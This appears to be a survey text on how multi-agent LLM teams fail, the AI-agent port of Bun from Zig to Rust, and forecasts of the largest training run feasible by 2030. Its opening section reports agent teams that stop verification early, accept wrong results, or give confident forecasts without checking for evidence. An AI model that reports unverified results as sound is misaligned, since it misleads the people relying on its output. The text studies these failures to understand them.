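Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) made a catalogue of such failures in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* Experts first studied logs of agent teams at work to define the types of failure, and a language model then labelled logs on a larger scale, according to *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026). *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives the size of the collection as 1,642 logs from seven frameworks, which are software packages for building agent teams. The catalogue has 14 types of failure in three groups:

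- faults in the system's design, such as poorly specified tasks and roles;
- misalignment between agents, where information goes wrong as one hands work to another;
- faults in verification, where the team stops too early or accepts a wrong result.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes forecasting teams. In one team, agents criticised each other's estimates until the minority with the better view gave it up. In another, which worked like an assembly line, later agents didn't check whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence, and the team gave a confident probability anyway.

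A catalogue can't show that a single agent would have avoided these failures, and some of the failure types it lists may not be harmful. For example, in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applies the same labels to other runs, Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of its successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. Labels assigned by a language model may also be unreliable, because *MAESTRO* (2026) finds that different models can attribute the same failure to different causes.

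*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that three of the 14 failure types, including lost conversation history, don't arise in systems where each agent keeps its own context. A fairly small sample seems enough to find the main problems. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 26 detailed types, and samples of 50 runs contained every broader category.

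### The port of Bun to Rust

Some very large jobs suit many agents. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Genewein and colleagues report that in 2026 AI agents translated its roughly 500,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust in under two weeks.

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, that he works there, and that he used a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5 for much of the port. He therefore had an interest in the port's success, but there is outside evidence that the new version works. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside Anthropic's Claude program and concluded that the new version was already running on millions of devices.

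According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate patterns in the Zig code into Rust before the agents wrote any code, and Claude recorded the decisions in a guide. Willison adds that the process included trial runs and adversarial review, in which a reviewer looks for faults in the new code.

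The job could be divided because the design was already settled in the old program. An agent translating one file needs the old file, the guide and the points where the file connects to others, but it doesn't need to negotiate with every other agent. Reading the shared guide takes each agent the same amount of work however large the team is, so the total work of reading it grows with n rather than with the number of pairs.

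The result was also easy to check. Rust's compiler, which turns the code into a working program, rejects many kinds of mistakes, including common memory errors. Any JavaScript program that ran on the old version can test the new one, since both should give the same output. A team writing a new program of this size has no old version to compare with and has to make design decisions as it goes.

At about ten tokens per line, 500,000 lines come to 5 million tokens, too many for a million-token context. A single agent would therefore also have had to work piece by piece. Nobody has reported a port by a single agent, so it is unclear how much time the additional agents saved.

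Genewein and colleagues list other large AI projects with the same two features. One produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can check. Another found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, tested them and drafted repairs. Work on one manuscript or flaw usually depends little on work on the others, so these projects could grow without much coordination.

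### Multi-agent scaling laws and better models

Genewein and colleagues think that a group's abilities might grow in proportion to its size, or even faster. They call such relationships "multi-agent scaling laws". Among the studies they cite are Toby Ord's *Swarm scaling* (2026) and *Economy of Minds* (2026) by Qi and colleagues. This research examines how larger teams use more tokens to finish sooner, and how that trade-off depends on the task and the team's organisation. The evidence for one general law is weak. Kim and colleagues cite work by Qian and colleagues in which performance rises along an S-shaped curve and levels off, but they also cite a survey that found no universal pattern. Their own results, which range from +81% to −70%, fit the survey better.

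The experiments show no clear sign that better models improve coordination by writing clearer messages and misreading fewer of them. Stronger models scored higher in every structure, but the fitted equation showed no significant link between a model's ability and how much it gained from more messages. In centralised teams, the quality of the workers mattered more than that of the coordinator. A team with GPT-5 workers and the weaker GPT-5 nano as coordinator scored 21% on BrowseComp-Plus, and one with the roles reversed scored 19%. A team using only GPT-5 scored 34%.

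According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues argue that better models won't be enough, because even capable individuals can fail in a badly organised group. The Bun port doesn't settle whether they are right, because it had both a newer model than any in Kim and colleagues' experiments and an unusually good plan.

Genewein and colleagues are more hopeful about very large groups. People need layers of managers partly because they communicate slowly, whereas an AI coordinator could deal with every worker directly. In the example above, a coordinator with a million-token context could hold ten rounds of updates from 200 workers, though it might not use such a long text well. Kim and colleagues suggest that agents might eventually share their internal calculations instead of writing messages. Either change would make communication more efficient, but neither would help with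 a task like PlanCraft, which has no parts to divide among agents.

Genewein and colleagues note that today's teams gain mostly from working in parallel, because their members are often the same model with different instructions. Real specialists might add abilities that copies lack. Cheaper computing will make teams more affordable, but a single agent will get cheaper at the same rate, so the comparison won't change.

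## A forecast of the largest training run possible by 2030

A large training run needs electricity, chips with fast memory, enough data, and a way to make all the chips work as one machine. In August 2024 Epoch AI estimated how large a run each of these would allow by 2030, and concluded that 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was feasible. That is about 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4, which took about 10,000 times as much as GPT-2. The existing trend led to the same number, since the largest runs of 2024 took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and training compute was growing about fourfold a year.

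The forecast covers what is feasible, not whether any company will pay for it. Epoch AI estimated that the chips and servers for a three-month run would cost about $200 billion.

### The four limits

| Limit | Supply for one run by 2030 | Range (FLOP) | Middle (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 9 × 10²⁹ |
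| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| Latency | 290–440 microseconds of delay per layer | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 2 × 10³¹ |

Epoch AI gives each range an 80% chance of containing the true value. The middle value for chips is Epoch AI's median estimate, and the other three are the geometric midpoints of their ranges. A run needs all four resources, so the scarcest one sets its maximum size. At the middle values, power is the scarcest, so doubling the number of chips would not allow a larger run. But the ranges overlap, so data or chips could be the limit instead.

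Epoch AI based its power estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s in 72 days. Each H100 needs about 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, so the run needed 27 MW. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit numbers to double that gain, and runs to last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed 24-fold, so the larger run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 GW.

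The largest AI company might have 8 GW of US data centre capacity for a single training run in 2030. US data centres had a capacity of about 40 GW in 2024, which would grow to 90 GW by 2030 at 15% a year. Uses other than AI would take 60 GW of that, leaving 30 GW for AI. The 8 GW estimate assumes that the company holds a third of the 30 GW and puts 80% of its share into one run.

Epoch AI found that the bottlenecks in chip production were HBM and packaging, the step that mounts a processor and its HBM stacks on a common base. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors, would need only about 5% of its capacity for that generation of chip to make the two million H100s expected for 2024. It was more than doubling its packaging capacity that year, from about 15,000 wafers (the discs that chips are made on) per month to about 34,000, and planned to add 60% a year through 2026.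 Epoch AI assumed that production of AI chips would grow by 30% to 100% a year until 2030, then subtracted the chips that rival companies would buy and those needed for inference.

The data estimate includes images, video and audio as well as text. Developers usually increase model size in proportion to data, at about 20 tokens per parameter, so compute grows with the square of the data. A 50-fold uncertainty about tokens therefore becomes a roughly 3,000-fold uncertainty about FLOP. The data may also run out sooner than the table suggests. *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 essay, cites measurements in which mixture-of-experts models needed three to six times as many tokens per active parameter as dense models.

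### The latency wall

Training is a sequence of steps. In each one, the chips process a batch of text, compute a correction for every parameter and apply it. The next step starts from the corrected parameters, so it has to wait. Within a step, the batch passes through the layers one after another, and the chips then compute the corrections from the last layer back to the first. More chips can share the work inside a layer but can't change this order. Each layer also has a minimum delay, because a chip needs a few microseconds to start a calculation and a few more to exchange results with other chips. A run can finish only if

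steps × layers × delay per layer ≤ time allowed

The latency wall is the training size at which this stops being possible. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculate it for a three-month run.

1. A layer takes two matrix multiplications on the way forward and two on the way back. Each needs at least 9 microseconds, so the delay per layer is 36 microseconds.
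2. With 100 layers, a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.
3. Three months are about 7.9 million seconds, which leaves room for 2.2 billion steps.
4. At 4 million tokens per step, the model sees 8.8 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
5. At 20 tokens per parameter, it has 440 trillion parameters.
6. At six FLOP per parameter per token, the run takes 2.3 × 10³¹ FLOP.

Adding chips cannot make a larger run of this kind finish within three months. Current runs are far from this limit, since in 2024 a single multiplication typically took 1 to 10 milliseconds, over a hundred times the minimum delay.

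The size of the largest run grows with the square of the number of steps, because the model grows along with its data. Cutting the delay to a tenth would therefore raise the limit a hundredfold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt that anything like present networks could raise it further. Squaring also magnifies errors in the inputs, and they trust the result only to within one or two orders of magnitude.

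Epoch AI used very different inputs and got a similar answer. It allowed nine months and used batches of 60 million tokens, a rumoured figure for GPT-4. But it put the delay at 400 microseconds per layer, since signals between many servers pass through several levels of switches. Its rule for the shape of models also implies nearly 700 layers. These differences largely cancel, giving a limit of 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The higher range in the table assumes that batches can grow with the model.

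### Where chips start to wait for data

Training becomes less efficient well before it reaches the wall. Suppose eight chips share the multiplication of two square matrices by halving each of its three dimensions. Each chip does an eighth of the arithmetic but needs a quarter of the data, so it needs twice as much data per operation as a single chip doing the whole multiplication. With 512 chips, each needs eight times as much. An H100 can do about 300 multiplications in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its own memory, and the links between servers are much slower than that memory. If the pieces get too small, the chips spend their time waiting for data.

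Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month runs on different hardware and looked for the run size at which chips fall below 80% of the efficiency that a single chip can sustain. The table gives their results for dense models.

| Hardware | Efficiency falls beyond (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| A100 servers | 3 × 10²⁸ |
| H100 servers | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| H100, delays cut to a tenth | 10²⁹ |
| H100, fast links between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ |
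| H100, both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ |

The H100 does slightly worse than the older A100 because its arithmetic improved more than its network. The last row can lie beyond the wall calculated above because shorter delays also move the wall.

Beyond these thresholds, a run costs more per operation, but adding chips still makes it faster until it reaches the latency wall. Epoch AI's forecast of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is ten times the threshold for H100 servers, so such a run would waste a lot of computing power on a 2024 network. Networks have improved since then. Fast links connect eight processors in a standard H100 server and 72 in Nvidia's Blackwell racks.

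### Larger batches and fewer layers

Doubling the batch halves the number of steps, which by the square law permits a run four times as large. The difficulty is that larger batches eventually stop helping. Each correction is an average over the batch, and a small batch gives a noisy average. A larger one gives a better estimate of the right direction, but once the estimate is good, extra tokens add almost nothing. In a model that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph take from earlier research, a batch of size b achieves this fraction of the best possible progress per step:

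1 / (1 + noise/b)

When b equals the noise, the step makes half the maximum progress. A batch ten times larger makes 91%, so ten times the computation yields only 1.8 times the progress. The batch size at which returns start to diminish in this way is called the critical batch size.

The critical batch size rises as a model improves, because it takes more examples to reveal the remaining errors in a nearly correct model. How fast it rises is the most important unknown in the calculation. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume it grows with the sixth root of training compute, so that a run 1,000 times larger can use batches about three times as large. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported something close to the cube root, which would allow batches ten times as large. With DeepSeek's rule, the efficiency threshold for H100s rises from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, and data movement stops mattering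 for any run anyone could afford. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider DeepSeek's rule optimistic, partly because many of DeepSeek's models were small for the amount of text they trained on.

A model with fewer, wider layers would help in the same way. Halving the number of layers also permits a run four times as large. Among the published models that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph examined, those with ten times as many parameters had about 1.9 times as many layers. They found little research on how much worse a flatter model would be. Epoch AI mentions experiments that removed up to half of the middle layers from trained models with little damage. This is encouraging, but removing layers after training is easier than training without them.

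### Spreading one run over several sites

A company that can't get 6 GW in one place can divide the run among several data centres. Each site keeps a copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. At the end of each step, the sites add up their corrections to the model, and all of them apply the total. The sites exchange no data within a step, so long distances between them are tolerable, but such distances would be unworkable if the model's layers were split across sites.

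Epoch AI considered an 11,000 km fibre loop joining the main data-centre regions of the United States. Light takes 55 milliseconds to travel round it, and combining the corrections takes two rounds, or 110 milliseconds. About 240 million such exchanges fit into 300 days. With batches of 60 million tokens, that allows a training run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, so distance is not an obstacle.

The amount of data sent between sites is more demanding. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP trains about 41 trillion parameters on 820 trillion tokens. With the same batch size, it takes about 14 million steps and has 1.9 seconds for each. If the correction to each parameter takes one byte and the data go round twice, each site has to send about 82 TB per step. One of the largest network switches of 2024, at 51 terabits per second, would need nearly 13 seconds to send that much. Epoch AI expected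 links of 4 to 20 petabits per second between sites by 2030, and at 4 petabits per second the transfer takes 0.16 seconds.

At the price of one transatlantic cable, such links would cost less than 2% as much as the chips and servers. That cable carries 200 terabits per second and cost $165 million, so 20 of them would supply 4 petabits per second for $3.3 billion. Costs on land may differ.

Google has already trained a model, Gemini Ultra, across several data centres, according to the technical report on the model, which was announced in 2023. The report doesn't say how far apart the sites were. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, forecasts that the practice will spread. Reinforcement learning makes it easier, because much of the work is generating attempts at problems. Distant sites can do that separately and send back only text.

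### The forecast after two years

The largest training runs with published estimates were ahead of the trend. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, both from early 2025, each took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly three times what fourfold yearly growth implied for that date. The estimate is rough because it assumes 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed for three and a half months. The record then seems to have stalled for a while, as GPT-5, released in August 2025, appears to have taken less training compute than GPT-4.5. The trend implied 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP by August 2026, but developers disclose so little that it is hard to tell whether anyone had reached it.

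The hardware for much larger runs already exists. Colossus 2 had about 440,000 Blackwell processors in June 2026, each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. Under the assumptions used for Grok 3, they could complete a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a size that the trend doesn't reach until late 2027. By this measure, the largest developer was more than a year ahead of the forecast.

Power supply also grew faster than Epoch AI assumed. Its central case was 30 GW for AI in the United States in 2030, and AI data centres worldwide reached about that capacity at the end of 2025. It considered campuses of 1 to 5 GW likely by 2030, and Meta's Hyperion passed 1.6 GW in 2026. Epoch AI deliberately relied on utilities' growth forecasts and left out companies that install their own turbines instead of waiting for a utility.

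The chip forecast holds up well. If production grows 30% to 100% a year and each year's chips are 44% faster than the last, total computing power grows 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. *AI in 2030* found growth of 2.3-fold a year, near the middle of that range, but this figure predates the worst of the memory shortage.

Epoch AI foresaw part of that shortage. It named HBM as one of the two bottlenecks in chip production, reported that makers had nearly sold out until 2026, and noted that HBM was taking factory capacity from ordinary DRAM. It did not predict that ordinary DRAM would become scarce too, or that prices would multiply. It also expected power to run short before chips, but the fastest builders seem to be running short of chips first. SpaceXAI found enough power within months, while HBM is still scarce.

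Epoch AI was most wrong about how companies would divide their computing power. It assumed that they would use 80% for training and 20% for inference, but *AI in 2030* reports that inference has taken 60–80%. With only 20–40% left for training, the 8 GW in Epoch AI's central case falls to 2–4 GW. The faster growth in total capacity may make up for this, but a company with paying customers will hesitate to take so many chips away from them for months.

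Training has also changed since the 2024 forecast, which treats a run as one long pass through a data set. Recent models owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning after that pass, and *AI in 2030* cites reports that this second stage could soon use as much compute as the first. This stage also has a different time limit, because a model has to finish its attempts before it can learn from them. If attempts took 100 seconds to write, about 79,000 rounds would fit into three months, compared with the billions of steps in the latency calculation. Developers can overlap the rounds by training the model on attempts from a slightly older version. The published experiments that *Slowdown After 2028* describes used only 150 to 450 rounds, so training was still far from this limit in 2025.

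That essay questioned whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities. In one study it cites, trained models did better than their originals when allowed a few attempts per problem but worse when allowed many, with the crossover between 8 and 400 attempts. This suggests that the training made models more reliable at what they could already do. If so, progress would still depend on the size of the first stage. Measured capability has grown faster since reasoning models appeared, which is evidence against the strongest version of this view, but it's unclear how much of the speedup came from reinforcement learning and how much from other improvements.

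### Later forecasts for 2030

| Forecast | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) | Power for the run |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 2 × 10²⁹ | 6 GW |
| *AI in 2030* | 10²⁹ | 10 GW |
| Epoch AI with the Electric Power Research Institute | not given | 4–16 GW |
| *Slowdown After 2028*, extended to 2030 | 10²⁹ | not given |

*AI in 2030* has half the computation of the earlier forecast but more power, because it assumes a shorter training run. In 2024 Epoch AI expected runs to grow to about 216 days. A year later it thought they had settled at around two months, because a run that takes too long is overtaken by one that starts later with better chips and methods. The two forecasts imply nearly the same computation per gigawatt per day.

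The largest training run is also limited by the world's total computing power, which *AI in 2030* says has been growing 2.3-fold a year, while training compute has been growing four- to fivefold. Training compute can keep growing faster than the total only while each record run uses a larger share of the world's chips. That share was about 2.5% in 2025. If runs don't get longer, it will roughly double every year and reach 26% in 2028 or 2029. The 2024 study's central estimate was that one company could put 26% into a single run, with a range of 16% to 40%. Once the share stops rising, the largest run can grow no faster than total computing power.

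### Lead times

In a 2025 article, Epoch AI argued that growth would instead slow because investors won't commit a trillion dollars at once to something with such uncertain returns. They pay for one expansion, see what it earns, and then decide on the next. Each round takes longer than the last because larger projects take longer to complete.

| What the company has to do | Size of investment | Lead time |
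|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large one, with a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Have a new chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing hardware in 2025, and its stock was growing 2.2-fold a year, which would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times would delay it to around 2035. Epoch AI admits that there is little evidence on how far money can shorten lead times, and it inconsistently gives eight months per tenfold increase in one place.

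Later events count against the middle rows of the table. Colossus 2 took less than 16 months to reach about $36 billion. Epoch AI had also cited Meta's Hyperion as an example of a long project, with 1.5 GW due in late 2029 or 2030, but Hyperion exceeded that in 2026. The last row is harder to dismiss, because nobody has found a way to build chip factories that quickly, and most of the large memory plants that would ease the current shortage won't start before 2028. If lead times slow growth at all, they will probably do so more through the supply of chips than through buildings and power.

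### When funding stops growing

*Slowdown After 2028* begins with spending. The computing power of the largest training systems grew about 160-fold between GPT-4's in 2022 and those planned for 2026, or 3.55-fold a year. Chips deliver 1.4 times as much computing power per dollar each year, which explains only a small part of this growth, and the rest came from higher spending.

| Year | Cost of the largest training system |
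|---|---|
| 2024 | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | $140 billion |
| 2030 | $770 billion |

The essay describes $140 billion as barely plausible and $770 billion as out of reach unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. If spending stops rising after 2028, only the 1.4-fold annual improvement in chips remains. Repeating the 2,000-fold growth of 2022 to 2028 would then take another 22 years, until about 2050.

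This pessimistic argument nearly agrees with Epoch AI's forecasts for 2030, though the two differ about the rest of the 2030s. The $140 billion system of 2028 could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. By 2030, better chips would double that to 10²⁹ FLOP at the same price, matching the figure in *AI in 2030*. The essay counts 16-bit operations. With the 8-bit numbers that Epoch AI assumed in 2024, the same system would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

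The essay probably exaggerates this slowdown. A commenter calculated from the supply of chips instead of money, and expected production to keep growing by about 30% a year and chips to improve by 20% a year. Together these give 1.56-fold growth a year, which would shorten the 22 years to 17. Nvidia might also have to accept smaller profits if demand weakened. The essay's author replied that such a cut could happen only once and would save less than three years.

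The essay underestimated costs and perhaps budgets too. Colossus 2 cost about $81,000 per processor, while the essay assumed $55,000 for the same generation. Yet SpaceX now plans about 13 GW for 2027, which would cost nearly $500 billion at the price of Colossus 2. If it builds even a third of that, it will exceed the essay's figure for 2028 a year early, though across several sites. Spending on this scale can continue only if customers eventually pay for it. *AI in 2030* finds that the revenue of the largest AI developers has been growing two- to threefold a year, which would bring it to hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. A system costing $770 billion is conceivable if that growth continues. Otherwise, the largest training run will stop growing at its present pace, even if the power and chips are available.
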